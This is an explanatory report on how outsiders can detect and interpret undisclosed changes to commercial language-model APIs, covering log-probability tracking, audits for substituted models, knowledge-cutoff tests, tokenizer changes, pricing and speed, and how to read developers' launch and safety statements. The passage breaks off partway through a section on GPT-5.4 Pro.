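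Suppose a tester asks a model to name a colour 100 times in March, always with the same prompt and settings, and it answers "blue" 60 times. In April the tester repeats the exercise and gets "blue" 40 times. To check whether chance could explain the gap of 20, the tester pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and measures the gap in "blue" answers between the groups. The tester repeats this thousands of times and finds a gap of 20 or more in fewer than 1% of the splits, so chance is a poor explanation and something has probably changed.

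The tester must decide in advance how rare a gap has to be before it counts. A common choice is 5%, which means the test will wrongly flag an unchanged model one time in twenty. This may be tolerable for a single test, but testing one model every hour would produce about one false alarm a day, and testing 189 models every hour would produce more than 200 a day. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold.

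Monitoring also has to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found a way to monitor a model for a few cents a year. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Users normally see only the token that the software picks, but some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually the top 5 to 20. These log-probabilities reveal small shifts that are hard to detect from the text. If the chance of "blue" fell from 60% to 57%, a tester would need thousands of answers to notice it from the text alone.

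The researchers send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. Even if nothing has changed, the log-probabilities vary a little from one request to the next. Other customers' requests on the same server can affect the calculation, and the next request may run on a different chip. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the results for each token. They measure the difference between two periods as

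S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared in the responses, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. S is the average distance between aᵢ and bᵢ across all n tokens. If a token is missing from one response's list, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list, since its real value can't be higher. They then shuffle the responses between the periods, as in the colour example, to see how often chance alone gives an S at least as large.

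They built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change this can detect. They took five small open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some versions for between 1 and 512 steps, using one real conversation per step. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to the weights.

They tested their method against two others. One compares the text of the models' answers, and the other compares their scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The accuracy figure is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

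| Method | Accuracy on TinyChange | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detected | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | about 1 in 1,000 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Comparison of answer texts | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two accuracy figures overlap, so the advantage over the algebra questions is clearer in cost and in sensitivity to deleted weights than in overall accuracy. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, a small adjustment to the weights after one conversation. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. For one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

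The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

None of the 37 detected changes was on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its snapshots stable, although the strict rule could have missed small changes. The researchers detected one change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure and one in xAI's Grok 4.

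Most endpoints don't return the log-probabilities that the method needs. Of the 710 working endpoints the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 164 did. These included all of xAI's models and several of OpenAI's, but the researchers don't list any Claude or Gemini models among them. A company can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

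Outsiders also need a record of the model's output from before the change. Once a company points an alias to a new version, they can sample the old one only if the company still sells it under another name. An outsider who starts testing after users complain may have no earlier output to compare with.

### Tests that need a copy of the model

Other methods compare an API with a reference copy of the model that the tester runs privately, and need only the text of the API's answers. They are meant for a different problem, in which a company advertises a well-known open-weight model but secretly serves a cheaper one.

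In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) get one answer to each prompt from the API and 100 from their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how predictable its words are to that copy, then see where the API's answer ranks among the other 100. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the models probably differ.

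The researchers tested this on models with compressed weights, a common way to cut costs. They varied the share of requests that went to the compressed model from none to all and averaged the detection rates. With each weight stored in 4 bits, the average was 39% to 64%, depending on the model. With 8 bits, it was 5% to 13%. Since the test flags about 5% of unchanged models, it hardly detected the lighter compression.

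Honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without saying so. To allow for this, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, first score each answer by how unlikely it is under their own copy of the model. They then find the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes much of the effect of the company's settings. Finally, they count the answers that are still extremely unlikely and compare that count with the counts from their own copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

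For each of 26 honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of trials. The researchers also simulated companies that diverted 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the researchers calibrated the rank-based test to allow for the same range of honest configurations, it detected no diversions in the settings where they compared the two tests.

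The results for successive versions of one model are the most relevant to updates. When a simulated company answered 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B with the older Qwen3.6-27B, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution in 33% of trials with short answers and 69% with longer ones. When the older model's longer answers came from its developer's own platform, the test detected the substitution in at most 7% of trials, even when a quarter of requests were diverted. A normal update affects every request, which should make it easier to detect, but two successive versions can write very similar text.

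Neither test works for closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, because outsiders have no reference copy to run. Log-probability tracking avoids this problem by comparing an API's current output with its earlier output.

### Changes too small to matter

Log-probability tracking is in one respect too sensitive for safety purposes. It can detect one step of fine-tuning on one conversation, which is very unlikely to make a model better at planning a cyberattack. A positive result shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is important.

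A large value of S doesn't settle this either. S measures how far the probabilities of the first token after "x" have moved, which has no fixed relation to what the model can do. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed. They think the provider probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Their method still counted it as one of the 37 changes.

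An important change can also leave the first token unchanged. In the invented Heron case, a monitor would probably have flagged the harmless retraining in May but found nothing in September, when the more dangerous Heron Max came out.

Finding no change is sometimes more useful than finding one. If a snapshot's log-probabilities hold steady while users complain that the company has secretly replaced the model, new weights are an unlikely explanation.

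### Serving faults, settings and hidden prompts

Users can notice a real decline in a model's answers and still be wrong about the cause. The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ. On 12 September, Anthropic reported on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. It closed the incident five days later.

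In *Anthropic*, the blogger Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Anthropic presumably said this because some users suspected a deliberate downgrade. A statistical monitor might well have detected a change in Claude's answers, which those users could have taken as proof of a new model.

In 2026, Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code and OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time could have misled people in the same way.

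Hidden prompts can have larger effects. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Anyone comparing Grok's answers from before and after would have found a change that came from the prompt rather than from training.

The tests that use a reference copy have the same weakness. Mei and colleagues found that *API-TAIL* flagged one company in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with longer ones because the company added its own system prompt, which it openly documented. When they left repetition penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, the test flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of trials with short answers.

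Even a missing space can cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues tried an older test, which compares answers character by character, on a model hosted by Hugging Face. The test flagged the model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cause of a change in a model's behavior. If several of a company's models change in the same hour, a change to the serving software is more likely than several new sets of weights. A change that disappears after a few days looks more like a fault that was fixed. If behavior under one model name changes on one service but not on another, as happened with the March version of Gemini, the company may have redirected the name to a different model.

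The best evidence of new weights is a measured shift that coincides with a new version field or a notice that the company has moved an alias. Without such a record, outsiders can only ask the provider. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

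## Inferring what kind of training took place from cutoffs, tokenizers, prices and speed

An outsider who has established that a model's weights changed still doesn't know whether the company trained a new base model or only repeated the post-training. The difference affects which rule applies. A model with a new base is more likely to count as a new frontier model than as an update, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to assess new frontier models in full.

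Companies can also do something in between, called continued pretraining, where they train an existing base model further in the same way as before, usually on newer text. This costs much less than training a new base model but can leave some of the same traces.

Developers often don't announce which kind of training they did, so outsiders look at how recent the model's knowledge is, how it splits up text, what it costs and how fast it runs.

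### Why a later cutoff suggests new training data

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no material. Most of a model's information about events comes from base training, because post-training uses much less material and mostly shapes how the model answers. If an updated model can answer questions about several more months of events, the company has probably either trained a new base model on newer text or continued pretraining the old one on it.

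A published cutoff can mean different things. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff, where the data ends, from the reliable knowledge cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but considers the model's knowledge most reliable only through January 2025. Anthropic writes on one help page that it trained Sonnet 4.6 on data up until August 2025, but its *Models overview* lists August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the training cutoff. An outsider who took one date from each page could wrongly conclude that the cutoff had moved by five months.

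A model's knowledge becomes patchy before its training cutoff partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so when the company collects its data, the web has relatively little about the last few months. *Dated Data* (2024) also attributes the problem to companies' imperfect tools for removing duplicate text and to the large amount of old material in new releases of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. As a result, a model's output can match an old version of a document better than the current one.

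A later cutoff doesn't show that a model is larger. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5. Yet Fable 5.2 costs $50 per million output tokens and Haiku 5.5 as little as 50 cents, so they are very unlikely to be the same size.

A later cutoff doesn't show a large increase in training computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token) times the number of training tokens, as Erdil explains in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). Suppose a company trains a base model on 15 trillion tokens, then continues training it on 0.6 trillion tokens of recent text. The cutoff might move by a year, but training computation rises by only 4%. If the company instead trained a new base model with three times as many active parameters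 on the original 15 trillion tokens, computation would triple and the cutoff would not move. Assuming no change in training methods, only the second model would exceed the twofold increase in OpenAI's 2023 trigger.

### Measuring a cutoff with dated events

Asking a model is the easiest way to find its cutoff, but the answer is often wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) compared models' own answers with their developers' declared dates and with the results of a test on news events.

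They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They kept the 1,713 questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, about seven for each week. For example, they kept a question about a celebrity's unexpected death but dropped one about the date of a public holiday. They told each tested model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and a second language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions.

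Finally, the researchers sorted the scores by date and used an algorithm to find where the average dropped sharply. They did not set the number of drops in advance.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
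| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | None given | December 2023 | February 2023, July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | None given | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

The two Mistral models are the most useful pair for judging updates. The self-reported cutoff was eleven months later in version 3.1 than in version 3, but the measured drops did not move. Someone relying only on the self-reported cutoffs would have inferred that version 3.1 had newer training data, probably wrongly.

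Even a developer's stated cutoff can be far from the measured one. The gap was ten months for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model answered few questions correctly even for the earlier period, so it may have known too little for the test to show where its training data ended. Model size affects the measurement in a similar way. Google declared the same cutoff for two sizes of its Gemma 3 model, but the last measured drop in accuracy came in May 2024 for the larger model and in January 2024 for the smaller one.

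Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may mark two stages of training. Anthropic would then have trained the base of Claude Sonnet 4 on data up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of newer material later. If so, outsiders could detect continued pretraining directly. But at least eleven models from nine companies show a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and the companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data then. The questions may instead have become harder at that point, or the web's coverage of events may have changed. The last drop is therefore safer to compare between versions.

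Refusals can also hide some of a model's training data, because developers often train a model to decline questions about events after its declared cutoff, even if its training included some later data. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions after its measured drop. If a company reduced these refusals in post-training, the update could appear to have been trained on months of news that the old version's training data already included.

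An outsider can reduce these errors by testing both versions on the same questions. The tester turns off web search, which could supply the answers, and asks for a best guess instead of allowing "I don't know". With seven questions about each week, two extra months of knowledge would cover about 60 questions. If the old version got 4 of them right and the new one 35, newer data would be by far the best explanation. The tester still couldn't tell whether the company had used that data in a new base model, in continued pretraining or in a large post-training set that happened to include recent facts.

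### The GPT-4o update of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. The update moved the model's cutoff "from November 2023 to June 2024", according to release notes reproduced in devicebase's *Deeper understanding and analysis of image uploads* (2025). OpenAI also called the updated model smarter "across the board". According to The Decoder, the company reported improvements in mathematics, science, programming and image understanding.

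Some outsiders noticed the change before they saw the notes. Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025) had already reported the new date when its author added OpenAI's official explanation on 30 January.

The starting date is slightly uncertain. OpenAI's documentation gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 snapshot, and Pęzik and colleagues measured a drop at the end of that month. The cutoff therefore moved by seven or eight months, which is too much to attribute to different ways of counting.

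OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a system card or an addendum for this update. GPT-4o's system card dated from August 2024, so it described an earlier version. The later cutoff and broad improvements were reasonable evidence that OpenAI had done more than adjust the model's tone, but they did not establish that the update required a new assessment, whether public or internal. Training on eight more months of text could have taken only a few per cent more computation, far less than the twofold increase in effective compute that was then OpenAI's numerical trigger for a new assessment. The improvements in mathematics and programming are better evidence of a rise in effective compute, but OpenAI published nothing that would let an outsider calculate the size of that rise.

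Like the other major GPT-4o updates, this one presumably involved new post-training. OpenAI did not mention a new base model, so the later cutoff most likely came from continued pretraining.

### GPT-5.2 and the later arrival of a new base model

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, noted that its cutoff was 31 August 2025, compared with 30 September 2024 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and called the jump "significant". The eleven-month jump made it natural to suspect a new base model, since the previous update had left the cutoff unchanged.

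Later reporting suggested otherwise. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* described it as the company's first fully retrained base model since early 2025. If that is right, OpenAI moved GPT-5.2's cutoff by eleven months without fully retraining a base model. GPT-5.2 could still have had a great deal of continued pretraining, and the report isn't a technical account from OpenAI. Still, it is a good reason not to treat even a long jump in the cutoff as proof of a new base model.

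The case also shows that cutoffs are only loosely tied to safety documentation. OpenAI published a safety document for GPT-5.2 that included tests of how well the model resisted attempts to get round its safeguards. The GPT-4o update had also moved the cutoff by many months, but apparently without any such document.

### Tokenizers, new inputs and longer contexts

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and each token has its own row of numbers in the model's weights. The model learns these numbers during base training. If a company replaces the tokenizer, many rows no longer match the text they were trained on, and the rest of the network has to adapt too. Companies therefore usually choose a tokenizer before training a base model and keep it through post-training.

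A new tokenizer is better evidence of deep retraining than a later cutoff, but not conclusive. Researchers have given existing open-weight models new tokenizers by training embeddings for the new tokens and then continuing to train the whole network. A company might do the same if the new tokenizer had large advantages.

Anthropic changed the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It called the model "a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6" but warned customers that the same input could now produce between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens. It also gives Opus 4.7 a later cutoff, January 2026, compared with August 2025 for Opus 4.6. Together, these changes make a new base model likely, despite the small version increment. Anthropic hasn't settled the question. It states in its Transparency Hub that it pretrained Opus 4.7 on large, diverse datasets, but it uses the same wording for Sonnet 5.5,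 and the statement would also be true of a model with an old base.

Outsiders can often check for a new tokenizer, because many APIs report how many tokens a request contained. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that counts the tokens in the same text for different Claude models.

A hidden system prompt can also raise the token count, if the API counts it. To distinguish this from a new tokenizer, the tester needs texts of different lengths. Suppose one text used to contain 100 tokens and another 1,000. A hidden prompt of 200 tokens raises the counts to 300 and 1,200, while a tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens raises them to 120 and 1,200. Only the shorter text distinguishes the two changes. Real tokenizers also affect English, other languages and code by different amounts, while a hidden prompt adds the same number of tokens to every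 text.

Some tokenizer changes are superficial, like the relabelled tokens that Chauvin and colleagues found on one endpoint, and need no new weights.

An unchanged tokenizer is almost no evidence about whether a developer trained a new base model. As far as Willison could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with a new tokenizer. Earlier models ranged from Opus 3, with a cutoff of August 2023, to Opus 4.6, with a cutoff two years later. Anthropic almost certainly trained several base models in that time and kept the same tokenizer.

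New kinds of input are harder to interpret. A model that accepts images or sound needs a component that converts them into numbers it can process, and training to use the result. A company can build in this ability from the start of base training or add it to an existing model. Sometimes separate software does the conversion instead. According to Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7, voice dictation counts as text input and text-to-speech software produces the audio, so a customer can talk to a model that processes only the written words.

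A longer context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is even weaker evidence. Companies commonly extend the window with a short extra stage of training on long documents, but they can also make a longer window available without further training. Customers could get a million-token window from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by including an optional setting in their request, and Anthropic charged a higher rate above 200,000 tokens. The model had the same name and date with and without the setting.

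### What determines price and speed

The chips that run a model produce each token by reading the model's active weights from memory and doing arithmetic with them. A larger model has more weights to read, so it is usually slower and more expensive to run. Outsiders therefore take a sudden change in price or speed as a hint that the company has swapped the model for a smaller or larger one.

The link is loose because companies don't serve one customer at a time. They collect requests into a batch and use each reading of the weights for all of them. Larger batches make each token cheaper, but every customer waits a little longer. The cost works out as

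cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a company rents eight chips at $3 an hour each. Together the chips serve 20 customers at once and produce 50 tokens a second for each customer. That makes 3.6 million tokens an hour for $24, or $6.67 per million. The company charges three times that, or $20 per million. The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time.

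| Change | Tokens per second for each customer | Cost per million tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $6.67 | $20.00 |
| A model half the size | 100 | $3.33 | $10.00 |
| Chips twice as fast at the same rent | 100 | $3.33 | $10.00 |
| Batches of 80 customers, with each served at 40 tokens a second | 40 | $2.08 | $6.25 |
| A price of 1.2 times cost instead of 3 times | 50 | $6.67 | $8.00 |

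Customers see only the speed and the price. In this example, they couldn't distinguish a model half the size from faster chips, and the largest price cut comes from bigger batches. Real systems are also constrained by memory and by the network between chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) includes these limits and finds the fastest speed a company can offer at each cost per token. A company can choose a different combination of speed and cost without changing the weights.

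A new tokenizer also distorts comparisons of price and speed. If the same text produces 1.35 times as many tokens and the price per token stays the same, the customer pays 35% more for it. At the same number of tokens per second, the model writes about a quarter fewer words per second.

Prices fall quickly even without a secret swap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. This estimate compares different models over time, so it doesn't show how fast the price of one model should fall. But competition and better hardware can also lower the price of an existing model.

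Speed can also stay the same when the base model changes. According to The Next Web, GPT-5.5 took no longer per token than GPT-5.4 despite its fully retrained base. An outsider relying on speed would have missed the largest change to OpenAI's models in over a year. Outsiders could, however, see that OpenAI delayed API access at that launch for additional safety work.

How long a user waits for an answer depends on the number of tokens the model generates as well as its speed per token. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 as a faster thinker "for fewer tokens". A model that reaches its answer in half as many tokens can finish sooner and cost less per task without being any smaller.

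### Estimating a model's size from outside

Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, used price and speed in December 2024 to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens a second at most, and GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and calculated how quickly and cheaply OpenAI could serve smaller versions of it on H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour.

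To run comfortably at the speed and price OpenAI offered, GPT-4o had to be much smaller than GPT-4. Erdil estimated that it was about an eighth of the size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, but warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2", so the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 400 billion.

The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended more heavily on profit margins. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens a second and charged $15 per million output tokens. Erdil calculated that a company with very efficient software might just break even serving a model as large as GPT-4 at that speed and price. Because Anthropic probably charged well above its costs, Erdil guessed about 400 billion parameters instead. The assumption about profit alone could therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than four. Thompson, a commentator who also publishes estimates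 of model size, treats price as only one of several inputs because some companies charge close to cost and others add a large profit.

With errors this large, the method can help identify a shift to a much smaller or larger class of model, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. It can't show whether an update is 30% larger than its predecessor or how the company trained it. Erdil thought OpenAI had probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, which involves new training even though the result is smaller and cheaper. A distilled model can need a full assessment, so an outsider can't assume that a price cut means the update is harmless.

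### The o3 price cut and the suspicion of a weaker model

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%. The price fell from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, as Willison reported. OpenAI released o3-pro the same day.

Some users suspected that OpenAI had replaced o3 with a cheaper model. In *OpenAI dropped price of o3*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user asked whether the new arrangement was basically o3-mini and o3 under different names. Another found a discrepancy that looked like proof. In April, OpenAI had reported a rating of 2706 for o3 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but in its charts for o3-pro it listed o3 at only 2517.

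A third user then pointed to a footnote. OpenAI had switched to a harder set of Codeforces problems because its models were close to the maximum on the old one, so the two ratings were not comparable.

OpenAI denied that it had changed the model. In a post quoted by LatestLY, it wrote that it had optimized the software that served o3 and that this was the "same exact model—just cheaper". Users also wondered whether OpenAI had quantized the model, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory and computation. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, ruled this out in a comment that Willison republished, writing that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name. The one exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias that OpenAI openly moved between versions.

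ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual reasoning puzzles, independently tested o3 before and after the price cut. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that in April, o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 when set to think for a low amount of time and 53% at the medium setting. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored no more than 3% at either setting. After the price cut, ARC Prize retested the dated snapshot, o3-2025-04-16, and "observed no difference in performance", according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*.

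The design had two strengths. ARC Prize could compare the snapshot with its own earlier results on the same kind of puzzles, instead of relying on OpenAI's charts. It also reports leading scores only on puzzles it does not publish, which makes it harder for a company to train on the answers (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Digitpatrox's conclusion that the retest confirmed OpenAI had not swapped the model is a little too strong. Its article doesn't give the retest scores, the number of runs or a margin of error. The hidden ARC-AGI-1 set has 100 puzzles, and if a model has a 53% chance of solving each one, its score will often move by five points through luck. A gap of up to about 14 points between two independent runs would not be unusual. Reusing the same puzzles should make the comparison more precise, because their difficulty doesn't change. Even so, the retest could rule out a much weaker substitute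 more easily than a slight loss from quantization. ARC-AGI-2 could add almost no evidence, because o3's score on it was already close to zero.

The retest and OpenAI's specific denials together make it very unlikely that OpenAI secretly replaced the model. Customers who took the price cut as a sign of new weights were very likely mistaken.

The case also shows why price alone is an unreliable guide to a model's size. Before the cut, o3 cost five times as much as GPT-4.1. Afterwards the two cost the same, and o3 was slightly cheaper than GPT-4o. Anyone who assumed that price was proportional to size would have had to divide their estimate of o3's size by five, although its weights had not changed. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to charge less, since the new price brought o3 into closer competition with models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, as VentureBeat noted.

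OpenAI made a similar cut a year later. Three weeks after it launched GPT-5.6, it lowered the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by about 80% and of Terra, the middle version, by 20%, but left the price of Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient serving systems, and adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put the company under pressure. OpenAI could have made these uneven cuts without new weights. Engineering alone might explain them, if the improvements suited small models best, but OpenAI may also have accepted lower profits where competition was strongest.

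### The signals compared

The strength in the last column refers only to how well a signal separates a new base model from further post-training. A signal rated weak can still help show that something has changed.

| Signal | Most likely explanation | Other explanations | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later declared cutoff | Newer training data | A different definition of the cutoff; continued pretraining | Weak to moderate |
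| Later measured cutoff, with search off | Newer training data | Continued pretraining; recent facts in post-training data; fewer refusals | Moderate |
| Unchanged measured cutoff | The same base model | A new base model trained on the same data | Weak to moderate |
| The model's own answer about its cutoff | Text in its training data or instructions | A real change in the data | Very weak |
| New tokenizer | A new base model | A new tokenizer fitted to an old base model; superficial relabelling; a hidden prompt, if the tester uses texts of only one length | Fairly strong |
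| Unchanged tokenizer | The company's usual practice | Any kind of training | Very weak |
| New kind of input | Substantial new training | A component attached to an old model; separate software that converts speech to text | Weak to moderate |
| Longer context window | A short extra stage of training | A new base model; a changed setting | Weak |
| Lower price | Cheaper serving or a smaller profit | A smaller or distilled model; quantization | Very weak |
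| Changed speed | Different batches, chips or serving software | A model of a different size | Weak |
| Large change in both price and speed | A model of a different size | New chips and a new pricing policy at the same time | Moderate for size, weak for the kind of training |

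## Reading what developers say about the change

Cutoffs, tokenizers and prices rarely establish how a company changed a model, but the company often says something about the change in a launch post, a system card or an employee's comment online. How much an outsider can learn from such a statement depends mostly on how specific it is and what the company stood to gain by making it.

### Specific claims, comparisons, marketing and silence

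Specific technical claims are the best evidence, because many employees would know if one were false and outsiders can sometimes check it. For example, OpenAI manager Ted Sanders wrote of the cheaper o3, "Weights are the same" (republished in Willison, 2025). That claim leaves almost no room for interpretation, and the results of ARC Prize's retest were consistent with it.

Other technical phrases sound just as firm but rule out less. OpenAI wrote that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3". This most naturally means that the two share weights, but OpenAI didn't define "underlying", and the phrase could also cover a lightly retrained version. Saying only that two models share a base model rules out even less, since the company could have redone all of the post-training. In the *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025), OpenAI wrote that two versions of o3-mini had the same base model but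 that it had improved the post-training between them.

A specific claim can also be true of one service but not another. Sanders promised that any changed model in the API would get a new name, but by then OpenAI had already changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times without renaming it.

Comparative claims describe how much better the new model is. They can be true whether the company trained new weights or only changed the scaffold, and they seldom specify a domain. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "a step function better than GPT-5.5", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, thought this seemed accurate overall. But his post also quotes the model's system card, in which Irregular, a company that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, judged Sol's abilities "on-par or slightly stronger" than GPT-5.5's. Sol succeeded 28% of the time on a set of long attack scenarios, about three percentage points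 more than GPT-5.5. It made clearer progress on some other cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI's phrase wasn't false, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean a large gain in every dangerous ability.

Marketing language is even less informative. Product names can mislead because companies reuse words with different meanings. "Max" marked a newly trained model in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, but it is a thinking setting in GPT-5.6. Superlatives such as "our most capable agentic coding model yet", from OpenAI's release note for GPT-5.3-Codex, would fit almost any launch. More usefully, OpenAI also wrote in that note that the model was the first to combine the Codex and GPT-5 "training stacks", a claim about training that is a good indication of new weights.

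A developer's silence about a change is the weakest evidence, though it is sometimes worth noticing. OpenAI's release notes for its Instant models are mostly about style and quality, so the lack of a technical explanation there means very little. An omission from a system card can mean more, because a company writes the card to describe what it tested. If its earlier cards covered a certain kind of product and a new one doesn't, outsiders can fairly ask why.

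### Why launch posts stress novelty and safety documents may stress continuity

A launch post helps sell a model, so the company gains by making the change sound large. In a safety document, it may gain by making the same change sound small. If little has changed, the old test results still apply, the company can release the model sooner, and critics will find it harder to argue that it skipped an assessment.

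In its launch note for o3-pro, OpenAI reported that the model "consistently outperforms" o3 in academic evaluations and that expert reviewers preferred it in every category they tested. OpenAI also referred readers to o3's system card for the safety details, because the underlying model was the same. Both statements can be true, but the results in that card were for o3, which by OpenAI's own account was weaker than o3-pro.

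An employee's remark can be both an admission and an advertisement. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, from late 2024, Mowshowitz discussed a comment by an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. He took it to mean that the results in o1's card came from an earlier, substantially weaker version than the one OpenAI released. Admitting this about a safety document was embarrassing, which makes the remark more believable, but it also promoted o1 by implying that the model was better than its published scores.

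Companies sometimes err on the side of caution in their safety documents. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated its new reasoning model as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. It said it did this mainly to prepare for future updates that might be more capable.

Outsiders should give the most weight to statements that go against the purpose of the document they appear in. A company has less reason to exaggerate when it admits in a launch post that a product runs on the old model, or in a safety document that it has changed the training.

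### GPT-5.4 Pro and the missing results

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. It presented Pro as the choice for people who wanted maximum performance on complex tasks, and published some of Pro's benchmark scores. In a forum post, Parv Mahajan and a co-author compared these with scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They had no biology results for Pro, so they inferred this from its record scores in areas such as expert questions and web browsing.

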